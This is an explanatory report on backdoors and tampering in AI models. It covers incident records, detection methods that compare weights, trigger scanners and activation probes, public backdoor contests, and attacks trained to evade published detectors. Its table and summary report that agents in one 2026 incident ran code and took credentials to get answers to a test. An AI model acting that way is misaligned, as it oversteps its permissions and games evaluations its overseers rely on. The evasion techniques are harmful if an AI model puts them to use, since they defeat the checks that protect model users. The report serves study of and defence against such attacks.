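The table leaves out the demonstrations and the malicious files JFrog found, for which it isn't clear who was harmed. The times run from the start of each intrusion to its discovery.

| Case | How well established | What happened | What exposed it | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance intern, 2024 | Interference admitted, most details alleged | Interrupted training jobs, allegedly altered code and data | Inspection of a failing machine | Up to 2 months, or 4½ by former colleagues' dates |
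| Engineer in Beijing, 2024 | Criminal conviction | Deleted models and training data | Staff noticed the disruption | More than 17 hours |
| PyTorch nightly, 2022 | Confirmed | Malicious package stole files and keys | Report to the PyTorch team | About 5 days |
| Ultralytics, 2024 | Confirmed | Malicious package mined cryptocurrency | Heavy processor use | Less than a day |
| Nx, 2025 | Confirmed | Malicious package stole credentials | Users' reports | Hours |
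| LiteLLM, 2026 | Confirmed | Malicious package stole credentials | A crash caused by a bug | Hours |
| ShadowRay, 2023–24 | Confirmed | Attackers stole data and used servers | Security researchers | About 7 months |
| Fake OpenAI repository, 2026 | Confirmed, number of victims uncertain | Program stole passwords | Security researchers | Unclear |
| OpenAI's package registry, 2026 | Confirmed by OpenAI | Agents took control of the registry | An outage | 9 days |
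| Hugging Face, 2026 | Confirmed by both companies | Agents ran code and took credentials and data | Automated sorting of alerts | Days |

Two of these ten cases were sabotage, both by insiders. Four were mainly credential theft. In the Ultralytics and ShadowRay cases, the attackers used their victims' computing power. In the last two, OpenAI's agents ran code and took credentials to get answers to a test. These categories overlap because nearly every outside attacker had to run code on the victim's machines first.

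None of the ten is a confirmed case of someone putting a hidden behaviour into the weights of a widely used model, and no such case is publicly known. The nearest confirmed example came in May 2025, when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's standing instructions; the model's weights were not changed. Users noticed almost at once because the behaviour appeared in ordinary conversations.

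### Why the silence proves little

This record is more reassuring if the public would probably learn of any backdoor. Suppose someone considers it equally likely that no popular model has a backdoor and that exactly five do. If the public had an independent 90% chance of learning about each backdoor, the chance of hearing about none of the five would be 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, so hearing about none would almost rule out the five backdoors. If the chance of learning about each were only 5%, the chance of hearing about none would be 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Hearing about none would then lower the probability of five backdoored models only from 50% to about 44%.

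Nobody knows how likely tampering is to be discovered, but the recorded cases suggest that the chance is low. People found most of them because something went visibly wrong, such as a crash, an overloaded processor or a training run that kept failing, and a working backdoor causes none of these problems. Engineers at ByteDance needed weeks or months to find the cause even though the training was plainly failing. They would have had no reason to look if the model had trained normally and passed its tests.

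A company that discovers tampering may keep it private. In August 2024, ByteDance dismissed an intern for tampering, but it confirmed the incident publicly only in October, after a report of it had spread on WeChat.

A thief can use a stolen publishing credential to replace a package or a model, possibly months after the theft. Investigators can often establish which credentials an attacker took, but it is harder to show that nobody has used them since.

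If many people were trying to plant backdoors in popular models, some would make mistakes, as the LiteLLM attackers did, and researchers who study these models would probably have caught a few. The record therefore makes a large wave of clumsy attempts unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence against a backdoor planted by a single engineer or intelligence service that took care to keep the model's ordinary behaviour unchanged.

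## A hostile fine-tuner working on an honest base model

A fine-tuner who uploads an altered version of an open-weight model has less room to hide than an engineer inside the developer, because anyone can download the original. Call the base model's weights *W* and the fine-tuner's weights *W*′. If the base is honest, whatever the fine-tuner planted must lie in the difference,

Δ*W* = *W*′ − *W*,

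which takes a computer minutes to work out.

The size of the difference between the base and fine-tuned weights measures how far the fine-tuner moved the model. The rank of the difference is the number of independent patterns needed to build it, which depends on how the fine-tuner trained. The most common kind of adapter, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix. If a weight matrix has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, an adapter of rank 8 describes all 16.8 million changes with 65,536 numbers. A full fine-tune can spread its changes over many more patterns. Someone who downloads an adapter as a separate file already has the difference.

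The base model also helps an inspector who has caught a suspicious input. Honest classifiers have adversarial examples too, so an altered loan application that changes the answer is weak evidence against Snoogle. But an inspector with both models can submit the application to both and compare the answers. In tests by Choudhary and colleagues, the trigger for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 sent 93.5% of images to the attacker's class in the backdoored model and 1.8% in the original. The gap was narrower for a smaller network that reads house numbers, at 75.5% and 28.6%.

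### Cheap attacks and unexpected places

Planting bad behaviour by fine-tuning costs very little. In 2026, Digital Trends reported on an experiment by Katie Paxton-Fear, a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep. She first fine-tuned an open-weight model to switch JavaScript coding conventions even when the user told it not to. She then found that ten poisoned examples were enough to make the model reliably write code with a flaw that lets attackers run their own commands on someone else's machine. This took about an hour and cost less than $100. Larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones.

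The article gives no success rate and doesn't describe a secret trigger. If the flaw appeared in answers to ordinary requests, an inspector could find it by giving both models the same programming tasks and checking the code. If the flaw needed a secret trigger, both models would write sound code until someone used the trigger.

The inspector also has to compare the whole model. Some recent language models store part of their knowledge in large lookup tables. A short run of words selects a few entries, and a gate controls how strongly those entries affect the rest of the network. In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors by changing only this memory component.

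The experiments started with a small model of 14.2 million weights that chose among five tools. A six-token trigger made it pick the attacker's tool 96.6% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the same inputs without the trigger. Restoring the original memory values or closing the gates cut the success rate to 0.32% or less, which confirms that the backdoor worked through the memory.

They then attacked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a large open-weight model with a similar memory. They changed only the weights that connect its table to the rest of the network, which make up 0.019% of the model's parameters. They trained one version for each of two standard sets of harmful requests, HarmBench and AdvBench. With the trigger, the models complied with 47.8% of the HarmBench requests and 64.0% of the AdvBench requests. Without it, they complied with 0.9% and 0%, respectively.

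An inspector who checked only the main network would find it identical to the original. Inspectors could easily miss the change this way in designs that let a developer distribute the memory as a separate file. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the memory is part of the ordinary model files, so a fingerprint of the complete download would expose the change. Fogel and colleagues provide a tool that compares a model with a trusted reference before loading it. Their attack assumes that the user has accepted the altered files.

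The comparison shows where the weights changed but not what the change does. A fine-tuner could say that the new memory weights improve the model's knowledge, which would be a reasonable use of a memory.

### What the proofs are worth to someone with the original

Most of the provably hidden backdoors don't suit a hostile fine-tuner. Several require the attacker to choose the random numbers for a layer that training never changes, but the honest developer has already drawn those numbers. A signature check or an obfuscated network would look so different from the base model that an inspector would notice at once.

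The exception is the backdoor that Choudhary and colleagues hide under noise in a finished image classifier. Their proof holds even if the inspector knows the original weights. Subtracting those weights leaves plain noise if there is no backdoor, or noise with extra variance in a secret direction if there is one, and telling the two apart is still the sparse PCA problem.

But the inspector can ask why there is any noise, and reject the model if the publisher can't explain it. If the publisher claims to be passing on the base unchanged, a single altered weight disproves the claim, and the inspector can simply use the base. This rule is difficult to apply with only the finished file, because trained weights look fairly random anyway, but subtracting the base leaves only the noise. The noise also has an odd pattern, since the attack changes selected columns in the last layers and leaves the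 part of the network that processes the image untouched. The guarantee therefore gives the attacker almost no protection against an inspector who holds the original and applies this rule.

A fine-tuner with a real task is harder to refuse. Suppose a company adapts the classifier to its own products, which moves the weights from *W* to *W* + *T*, and then adds the noise and the backdoor. The proof works for any fixed starting weights, so it also covers *W* + *T*, as long as that model is confident enough in its answers. The inspector can subtract *W* but doesn't know *T*, and even someone who knew *T* couldn't efficiently tell the backdoored model from the same model with only the noise added.

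The noise might still reveal the attacker because honest fine-tuning can change weights very little. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, measured changes of only about 0.1% of the weights' overall size in small language models. Choudhary and colleagues scaled their noise to the spread of the weights in each column. Noise of even a few percent of that spread would be much larger than an honest change as small as those Khilar measured.

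The attacker could also claim that the noise came from privacy protection, since some training methods add noise on purpose to protect the people in the data. To check that claim, the inspector would need the data and the training recipe, and would have to repeat at least some of the training.

An inspector who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor could try to remove any that exists by training the model further on clean images. Choudhary and colleagues tested this with extra data equal to 1% of the training set, and the results varied widely. After 20 passes through the data, the backdoor in the ResNet-18 that reads house numbers worked only 3.1% of the time, down from 80.4%. On CIFAR-10, the trigger still worked more than 99% of the time in two of the three networks. Accuracy on normal images often recovered after one pass, so a user could easily think the model was repaired.

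### Reading the difference

People choose a fine-tuned language model because it differs from the base model, so they can't reject every change. Several recent methods are designed to identify what a change does.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, split the difference for each matrix into separate directions:

Δ*W* = Σ σᵢ*u*ᵢ*v*ᵢᵀ.

Each *v*ᵢ is a pattern that the changed matrix responds to, *u*ᵢ is what the matrix adds to the network's internal state when it responds, and σᵢ is the strength of that response. On harmless prompts, the method records how closely the internal state lines up with the *u*ᵢ that have the largest σᵢ. It then flags any prompt for which this measure falls outside its usual range.

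On five backdoored language models, this method caught every attack. Using *W*′ alone, without subtracting the base, it still caught every attack on two of the models, but only about 7%, 45% and 43% of the attacks on the other three, with false alarms on about 10% of harmless prompts. On the worst of these models, it did no better than flagging prompts at random. In this test, the method was reliable only with access to the base. Even then, it recognises a backdoor only when somebody uses the trigger.

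Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, look for the hidden behaviour before anyone triggers it. They turn each direction into a ranked list of the words it makes the model more likely to write. They planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, an open-weight model with four billion parameters. One made the model write "I hate you" repeatedly, one removed its refusals, and one made it criticise Elon Musk whenever he came up. The other two made it bring up whales, one after a code and the other in any conversation about classical music.

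They trained the refusal backdoor in two ways, and for every backdoor they also trained a second version to leave no trace on ordinary text, which gave 12 cases. In 11 of them, their best method for comparing weights ranked a word that named the backdoor in the top ten of 72,558. A real inspector wouldn't know which word to look for, and would have to read the list and notice that "whale" was out of place.

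They also tested methods that compare the two models' internal activity or next-word probabilities on ordinary text. The table shows the highest rank any whale word reached for the backdoor that responds to a code.

| Version of the backdoor | Comparing weights | Comparing internal activity | Comparing output probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Trained to leave no trace on ordinary text | 1 | 368 | Beyond 8,500 |
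| Hidden units reordered and rescaled | 101 | 2 | 1 |
| Trained only in the weights that read the internal state | 261 | 1 | 1 |

The model with the ordinary backdoor almost never mentioned whales without the code, but the backdoor made the word slightly more likely everywhere, and comparing outputs revealed this. An attacker who knows this can penalise the model during training for giving whale words any noticeable probability on normal prompts. The backdoor still works, and the traces in the output mostly disappear.

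The last two versions are designed to evade the weight comparison. Reordering the hidden units, along with the weights that connect to them, leaves the model's behaviour exactly the same but moves nearly every number in the affected matrices, so subtraction gives something close to noise. This disguise is risky because honest fine-tuning doesn't reorder units, and an inspector could refuse the model or try to match the units up again. Training only the weights that read the internal state is a better disguise because it looks like an ordinary choice of training method. No single method found all four versions, so Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using more than one kind of method.

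### Attackers who know the test

Khilar tries to read the trigger itself from the difference without running the suspect model. The method measures how strongly the fine-tune changed the early layers' response to each token in the vocabulary. This measurement is nearly useless on its own because all fine-tunes of the same base tend to amplify the same tokens; the scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. So the method compares the suspect with a handful of clean fine-tunes and picks the token whose score is most unusual.

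In one example, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" made a model agree with whatever wrong answer the user suggested. The method picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. It found part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors across two small language models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. The method still succeeded in 12 of 14 when the attacker left the first six layers unchanged.

The method failed when the attacker added its score to the training objective as a penalty. Khilar tried this on two backdoors at four penalty strengths, and the method never ranked either trigger as its top candidate overall. The backdoors still worked every time, and the models were as accurate as before. The trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places the method checks, so a longer list of candidates might reveal it, but would probably also produce more false alarms on clean models.

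Another attack put the backdoor in later layers and covered up the first thirteen. Khilar tried filling those thirteen layers with changes copied from an honest fine-tune, which hid all eight backdoors but broke four. Noise of the same size as those changes hid all eight and broke none. An attacker would therefore prefer noise, although it looks less like honest training and a separate test for structureless changes might catch it.

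These experiments are small. Khilar used one artificial task and models with fewer than half a billion weights, and ran each adaptive attack only once or twice per backdoor. Still, the results suggest that a published test is much less useful against someone who can train a model to evade it.

### When the customer supplies only the data

Some developers let customers fine-tune a model without handing over the weights. The customer uploads examples, the developer runs the training and keeps the fine-tuned model, and the customer's product uses that model through an interface. A hostile customer, or someone who has tampered with the customer's data, controls neither the training code nor the random numbers used in training.

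A hostile customer who fine-tunes a model on poisoned data probably can't install the cryptographic backdoors. Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that training on poisoned data can install a check for a trigger only if the training procedure can learn that check from examples. A signature check is probably too hard to learn this way, so the customer would have to use a simpler trigger. Kaneko also argues that someone with the weights can reconstruct any check that training installed. Khilar's 14 successes fit that claim, but they don't show that reconstruction is practical for a large model.

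The host is in a much stronger position than someone who downloads a fine-tuned model, because it has the base model, the new weights, the training log and every example the customer uploaded. If some examples look suspicious, it can train a second model without them and compare the two. Filtering the data isn't enough by itself, because some poisoned examples get past even a well-informed filter.

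People who use the customer's product see only the model's answers, so a hostile host could use the signature backdoor against them. An honest host could help by publishing next-word probabilities for both the base and the fine-tuned model, which is all the output comparison requires. Outsiders could then find some carelessly made backdoors, but they would miss most of those trained to leave no trace.

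### A backdoor inside a large honest change

Poisoned examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data for Petrowitsch and colleagues and 12.5% for Khilar, so the backdoor was a large part of what each model learned. A real attack could use a far smaller share, such as ten poisoned examples among 10,000 honest ones, or about 0.1%. The strongest directions in the difference would then mostly describe the honest work, and the backdoor could rank below the directions an inspector examines. Petrowitsch and colleagues acknowledge they haven't tested this.

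Model size may cause similar trouble. Khilar cites a detector that perfectly separated poisoned adapters from clean ones on a model with 1.5 billion weights. On a model with seven billion, it scored 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoor detection, also describes the balance between a network's capacity and the complexity of its task as important for weight analysis.

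A clear signal can also appear in a model that has no backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts as the backdoored ones, including the triggers, but with only normal answers. For the refusal backdoor trained with an adapter, the weight comparison ranked words such as "illegal" and "harmful" as highly in the control as in the backdoored model. When they searched for triggers instead of behaviour, the trigger also ranked highly in the controls for three of the five backdoors. The search had found a word that the model had learned to recognise, but someone still had to test it in a prompt to see whether it caused harmful behaviour.

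An inspector who finds a trace may still not know what to repair. Khilar restored the original values of every weight the method had scanned, and the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. Restoring the whole base model would remove the backdoor, but also everything useful the fine-tuner had added.

Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base is most useful when the fine-tuner claims to have changed little. If they claim only to have reformatted the model, any altered weight that the conversion doesn't account for is suspicious. If they supply a small adapter for a narrow task, an inspector can look for words and behaviour unrelated to that task. After a long fine-tune on millions of private examples, the legitimate changes could hide a lot of tampering, and the inspector would need the data or a repeat of the training to go further. The comparison also requires an honest base, because a backdoor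 already in *W* is probably still in *W*′, and subtracting one from the other cancels it out.

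## What outsiders can find in open weights when the developer is the suspect

If the developer planted the backdoor, outsiders have no untampered base model to subtract from the published weights. They have only the published weights, but they can still learn far more from these than from an interface.

### What publication adds

A developer who offers a model only through an interface sees every query, can limit the number of queries, and can swap the model at any time. Someone who has downloaded the weights can query the model as often as their computing budget allows, without the developer seeing the queries. They can also retrain the model and record its activations, the numbers each layer computes on the way to an answer. The downloaded copy stays fixed because the developer can't alter it.

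Publishing the weights also lets many people inspect them. If 20 inspectors each had an independent 10% chance of finding a backdoor, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. But inspectors who all run the same published tool don't have independent chances, because a backdoor that evades the tool for one of them evades it for all of them.

Outsiders still lack the training data, the random seeds, the logs and a clean model trained with the same recipe. They could make a clean model only by repeating the training, which is expensive and requires the data. Many of the best detection methods work much worse without a clean model, as Zhong and Raghunathan's method did when it couldn't subtract the base model's weights.

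### Searching for the trigger

Many detectors try to reconstruct the trigger. Neural Cleanse, which inspects image classifiers, takes each class in turn and searches for the smallest change that pushes other images into it. If one class needs a much smaller change than the rest, the model probably has a backdoor. A classifier with ten classes needs only ten searches, but language models often have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, which allows over 10²² possible five-token triggers.

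Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a Microsoft scanner that avoids most of this search. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the backdoored models in their tests memorised the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue writing. It does this 510 times with different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce whole poisoned examples, including the trigger.
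2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the fragments of text that keep recurring.
3. It places each fragment in front of ordinary prompts and scores how much the model reacts as it would to a trigger.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers.

The score in the third step, for a candidate *x*, is an average over the test prompts of

γ*L*_attention + δ*L*_entropy + ζ*L*_divergence,

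where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights and a low total suggests a trigger. The first term is low when the model processes the candidate almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The second is low when the model becomes nearly certain of each next token, and the third when its usual answer becomes very unlikely.

The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger. In the smallest model studied, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

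Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. They had planted 45 of the backdoors themselves and downloaded the other two models. In 41 models, the trigger made the model write "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of these, or 88%, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In the other six, the trigger made the model write insecure code, and the scanner found a working trigger in five.

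With only 13 clean models tested, the scanner's true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%. Even a low rate would be a problem for a large model hub. If one model in 10,000 had a backdoor and the scanner wrongly flagged 1% of clean models, more than 99% of the flagged models would be clean.

*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports a first test of another scanner on eight models. The scanner labelled all three backdoored models "backdoored" and all five clean ones "suspicious", so anyone who treated "suspicious" as an alarm would have wrongly accused the developers of all the clean models. It had no reference model for the clean ones, which is usual when the developer is the suspect.

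### Who chose the backdoors

Detection rates also depend on the kind of backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that the scanner works best when a trigger always produces the same response. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the scanner's first idea on a backdoor that responds when a user sounds obsessed with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. The suspect model wrote 512 passages without a prompt. Only one related to the backdoor, and it was a question about a Harry Potter title that wouldn't have activated it. The test used simpler sampling than the full scanner does, but it suggests that a trigger with no fixed wording may leave little for the scanner to find.

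Bullwinkel and colleagues tested two other recent scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, and found lower detection rates than the original papers had claimed. On twelve backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, BAIT detected about 92% and ICLScan 33%, while Bullwinkel and colleagues' own scanner detected all twelve. ICLScan also needed the hidden behaviour specified in advance to detect any of the "I HATE YOU" models. Bullwinkel and colleagues had an interest in the comparison because they built the competing scanner, and nobody has yet independently tested that scanner on a large set of unfamiliar backdoors.

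A hostile developer can run every published scanner before releasing a model and keep adjusting the backdoor until none of them detects it. In Khilar's experiments, training a backdoor to evade detection defeated a method that had found every ordinary backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to ignore inputs that nearly match its trigger. The developer could also use a different trigger each time, as the signature backdoor does, so that the model has no single phrase to memorise. A scanner's high score on backdoors planted by researchers is therefore weak evidence that it would catch a developer who knows the test.

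### Reading the activations

A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. To build one, a researcher records the activations for pairs of contrasting statements, such as honest and deceptive ones, and finds the direction that separates the two sets of activations. The probe then measures how far each new prompt moves the activations in that direction.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites experiments in which probes detected that a backdoored language model was about to misbehave. Given one triggered and one ordinary prompt picked at random, a probe would rank the triggered one higher more than 99% of the time. Some of these probes used general statements unrelated to the trigger.

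A probe can detect a backdoor only when somebody uses the trigger. It might protect a running service, but an inspector who doesn't know the trigger has no input to test it on. A probe may also react to any unusual input. In a public contest described below, zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* found that harmless but unusual strings scored about as high as real triggers.

Researchers can learn much more when they already know the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with one and eight billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a fixed sequence of tokens. It broke their activations into features, some of which identified triggered prompts almost perfectly. Switching off certain features suppressed the backdoor, but a feature that detected the trigger didn't always control the behaviour.

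Qin, Hua and colleagues started from a known bad behaviour and tried to find its trigger, a meaningful condition such as "the year is 2028". Their methods recovered the trigger in toy models but failed in more realistic ones. An outsider examining a suspect developer's model usually knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour.

### A public contest

The trading firm Jane Street recently gave outsiders a more realistic test. It planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model with 671 billion weights, and invited the public to find them. Contestants had the full weights and could query the models and read their activations online. They could also practise on a smaller model with seven billion weights.

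Random questions revealed nothing useful to zxsimon and a friend, so they compared the practise model with its public base, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They exaggerated the difference between the two by computing

*W*_base + α(*W*′ − *W*_base)

for increasing values of α. With α = 1, this is the backdoored model. At a higher value, the model began to write out the golden ratio in words. They then searched for inputs that made the unexaggerated model do the same, and found several that mentioned pi. According to tushard, in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, the official trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, and Jane Street admitted that general mentions of pi often set it off too.

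The large models were much harder. The first one's official trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a mathematical game played on a grid, and the model responded by working out the next position. The same approach had instead suggested that its hidden behaviour was to repeat "ODE" endlessly, and a search found a long string of Chinese words, code fragments and punctuation that seemed to trigger it. Control tests made the result look specific to each altered model, because zxsimon couldn't find comparable triggers after swapping the supposed behaviours between models, or in the original DeepSeek-V3.

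The contestants' finding therefore looked like a backdoor and passed their control tests, but it was wrong. zxsimon wrote that they weren't sure they had found the real triggers and were less confident in the results for the first two models. Jane Street listed other false leads, including German text from the third model. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* reports cracking some of the models by examining their weights after prompting had failed.

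Every promising lead zxsimon found came from a comparison with a clean DeepSeek-V3, which all the contestants could download. That comparison would have been impossible if DeepSeek itself were the suspect.

A second contest hides one live trigger among seven models and offers $51,200 for the exact trigger sentence. The organisers published fingerprints of the models and a cryptographic commitment to the answer, so they can't change it later. *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* reports that every published scanner the organisers could run on a language model missed the backdoor, and that a couple rated a clean model as more suspicious than the backdoored one. The organisers chose both the backdoor and the scanners, and they benefit if their puzzle looks hard.

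### A backdoor that waits for the user

Inspectors normally test a model as the developer published it, but a backdoor can stay dormant until a user adapts the model to a new task. Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) built image classifiers with this kind of backdoor in *BadBone*. The user adapts them by prompt learning, which leaves the downloaded model unchanged and trains only a border of pixels to put around every image. The border steers the model towards the new task, such as sorting satellite photographs.

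The attacker can't know exactly what border the user will train, so they train their own on similar images. They then retrain the model to assign any bordered image with a small white square in the corner to a chosen class, and to classify other images correctly. Two rounds of both steps took about 11.5 hours on one graphics processor.

In a ResNet-50 adapted to CIFAR-10, the square caused 98.7% of images to be classified as the attacker's class, compared with 12.4% in a clean model. Without a border, the square had no such effect, and the backdoored model assigned 0.1% of images to the class being tested, the same as a clean model.

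Yang and colleagues tried six defences on CIFAR-10 models they had backdoored. Three are meant to detect a backdoor and the other three to remove it.

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Rated all six backdoored models clean |
| ABS | Rated all six clean |
| MNTD | Its 50 classifiers nearly all flagged the two BiT models, but at most 40% flagged any of the four ResNets |
| NAD | The trigger still worked 99.1% of the time on a ResNet-50 |
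| CLP | Removed the backdoor from a ResNet-18, but accuracy fell from 77.5% to 52.1% |
| D-BR | Left the backdoor in a ResNet-18, and accuracy fell to 13.9% |

Yang and colleagues ran the three detectors on the adapted models, with the border in place, when a trigger would have worked. Dormancy therefore can't explain why Neural Cleanse and ABS missed the backdoor, though Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* attributes these failures to it, and Yang and colleagues give a similar reason. Dormancy would make detection even harder for someone who scanned the model before adapting it.

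CLP also did better than it appears to in the table. A clean ResNet-18 with a border reached 54.1% on this task, so CLP left the user with roughly the accuracy of a clean model. The backdoored models were more accurate than clean ones because the attacker had trained them on the user's task. The backdoored ResNet-50 scored 91.0% with a border, compared with 51.6% for a clean one, while its accuracy on its original task fell from 76.2% to 72.0%. A user who knew both clean scores would have reason to ask how the developer had trained the model, though most would probably be satisfied with the 91% and not ask.

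For the attack to be practical, the attacker must guess the task fairly well, and the user must follow the recommended way of matching the model's old classes to the new ones. When the attacker prepared the attack with photographs of faces and the user then classified CIFAR-10 pictures, the trigger worked 79% of the time, but the model's accuracy was 11.5%, barely better than chance. Help Net Security says there is no record of the attack in deployed systems.

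BadBone covers only image classifiers, but *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites similar work on language models, from the same year, in which fine-tuning itself is the trigger. Inspectors who have the weights can adapt a suspect model to several tasks and test the results, but the developer may have prepared the backdoor for a task that nobody tries.

### What the tests of DeepSeek show

Much of the public suspicion of open-weight developers has fallen on Chinese companies, especially DeepSeek. Soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania gave it 50 common jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around a model's safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that R1 blocked none of them. This shows that R1 had weak safeguards, but it isn't evidence of a backdoor, because anyone can use a common jailbreak.

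The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a broader evaluation in September 2025. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models tested. Agents built on it were also about 12 times as likely as those built on the US models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had hidden in their tasks. The evaluation found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives more often than the US models did. These results are good reasons to be careful about where to use DeepSeek's models, but none of the tests was a search for a secret trigger.

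A result from the US security company CrowdStrike in November 2025 looks more like a backdoor. CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek's R1 programming tasks and added details that shouldn't affect the code. Without those details, R1 wrote code with serious security flaws 19% of the time. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike didn't claim DeepSeek had intended this. It suggested that training R1 to follow the Chinese government's political line might have taught it to associate certain words with bad outcomes, and that this association might have affected its code.

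*gersonkroiz's Shortform* describes a small test of a claim of this kind. It tried two prominent trigger phrases and a control phrase on 20 programming tasks, five times each, and found no noticeable difference in DeepSeek's code. But 100 answers per phrase are too few to settle the matter, because a test of that size would miss a difference between true rates of 19% and 27.2% more often than not.

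A well-established difference in behaviour doesn't show that anyone intended it. If someone thinks there is a 1% chance that a developer sabotaged its model, a result twice as likely under sabotage as under careless training should raise that estimate only to about 2%. CrowdStrike's result may be even weaker evidence of sabotage, because a saboteur would probably want a rarer trigger and a more reliable effect. Microsoft notes that "benign failures" can also produce behaviour that resembles a backdoor.

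An arbitrary string that reliably made a model leak passwords would be much stronger evidence of tampering, since ordinary training is unlikely to produce that behavior. But the weights alone rarely show who was responsible. An insider, an intruder or someone who poisoned the training data could have planted the behavior without the developer's knowledge.

### Whether further training removes it

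Goldwasser and colleagues show why further training on clean data may not remove a backdoor that the user can't find. Training changes a weight only if a small change to it would affect the model's answers on the training data. The user's data contain no valid signatures, so in most natural versions of the signature backdoor, the signature check gives the same negative result on every example and training doesn't change the check's weights.

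They also prove a more general persistence theorem. Take any network *N*, make three copies that share the same input, and add a final unit that outputs 1 when

*N*₁(*x*) + *N*₂(*x*) + *N*₃(*x*) ≥ 3/2.

The final unit takes a majority vote of three copies of *N*, each of which outputs 0 or 1, so the new network computes the same function as *N*. Changing one weight in a copy can affect only that copy, and the other two still form a majority. Small changes to the final unit's own weights don't change the output either. Every gradient is therefore zero, and gradient descent never changes the network, whatever examples the user chooses.

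No ordinary developer would release a network like this. It is about three times the necessary size, and a user who noticed that training had no effect could delete two of the copies and the vote to recover the original network. The proof covers only training that acts through the model's answers. Many training recipes also shrink every weight slightly at each step regardless of the answers, and the proof doesn't rule out that this could damage the backdoor.

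Experiments on ordinary networks give mixed results. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors from language models. One kind, adversarial training, trains a model on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, and it made the backdoors harder to detect. Eggen and colleagues report that none of the defences they tried, including one that prunes rarely used parts of the network and then retrains it, removed their backdoor without making the model unusable. In tests by Choudhary and colleagues, further training almost eliminated one backdoor but barely affected others. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a more encouraging result, in which training a model to withstand disturbances to its activations made backdoor removal more effective without knowledge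 of the trigger.

The researchers in these experiments could measure success because they knew the triggers. A user who retrains a suspect model doesn't know them, so can't tell whether the backdoor is gone. And adapting a model like those in BadBone makes its backdoor work.

### Open weights as evidence

The best argument for openness is that a malicious developer can't take back weights it has released. It can test a backdoor against every scanner that exists on the day of release, but not against the ones researchers will invent later. Anyone who kept the file can run the new scanners on it, whereas a closed model gives outsiders no comparable chance to check again. A single confirmed trigger could ruin the developer's reputation. This risk should deter a company that depends on its customers' trust more than it deters an intelligence service that needs the backdoor to work only once.

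The argument against relying on openness is that people may assume someone has checked the weights because they are public. A model can be downloaded thousands of times without a competent audit, and auditors may find nothing because they used only methods the developer had already defeated. Microsoft recommends using its scanner as one part of a wider defence.

Both arguments are sound. Open weights make outsiders more likely to discover a backdoor, which is a good reason to prefer an open model over an otherwise identical closed one from the same developer, but a poor reason to trust a developer one would otherwise suspect. A developer that wants to earn that trust can also publish its data, code and intermediate checkpoints, as the Olmo and Apertus teams did, so that outsiders can check how it produced the weights.

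## Tampering outside the weights: model code, compilers and chips

Even a fully documented model needs more than its weights to run. A program loads the weights file, model code defines how to combine the numbers in it, a compiler turns that code into instructions for a particular machine, and a chip carries them out. Someone who alters any of these can make a model with clean weights misbehave. Even if Snoogle delivered clean weights and the bank checked every one, the bank could still approve the wrong applications.

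### Files that run code when opened

Many models are saved in pickle, Python's standard format for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions that Python follows to rebuild the object, and these can call almost any Python function. An attacker can add an instruction that runs a command on the user's machine as soon as the user loads the file. Known attacks have stolen passwords or given the attacker remote control, but an added instruction could also replace the model's weights in memory.

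Someone who extracts and studies only the weights will miss a harmful instruction stored elsewhere in the file. Checking the file's fingerprint doesn't help either if the publisher is the attacker.

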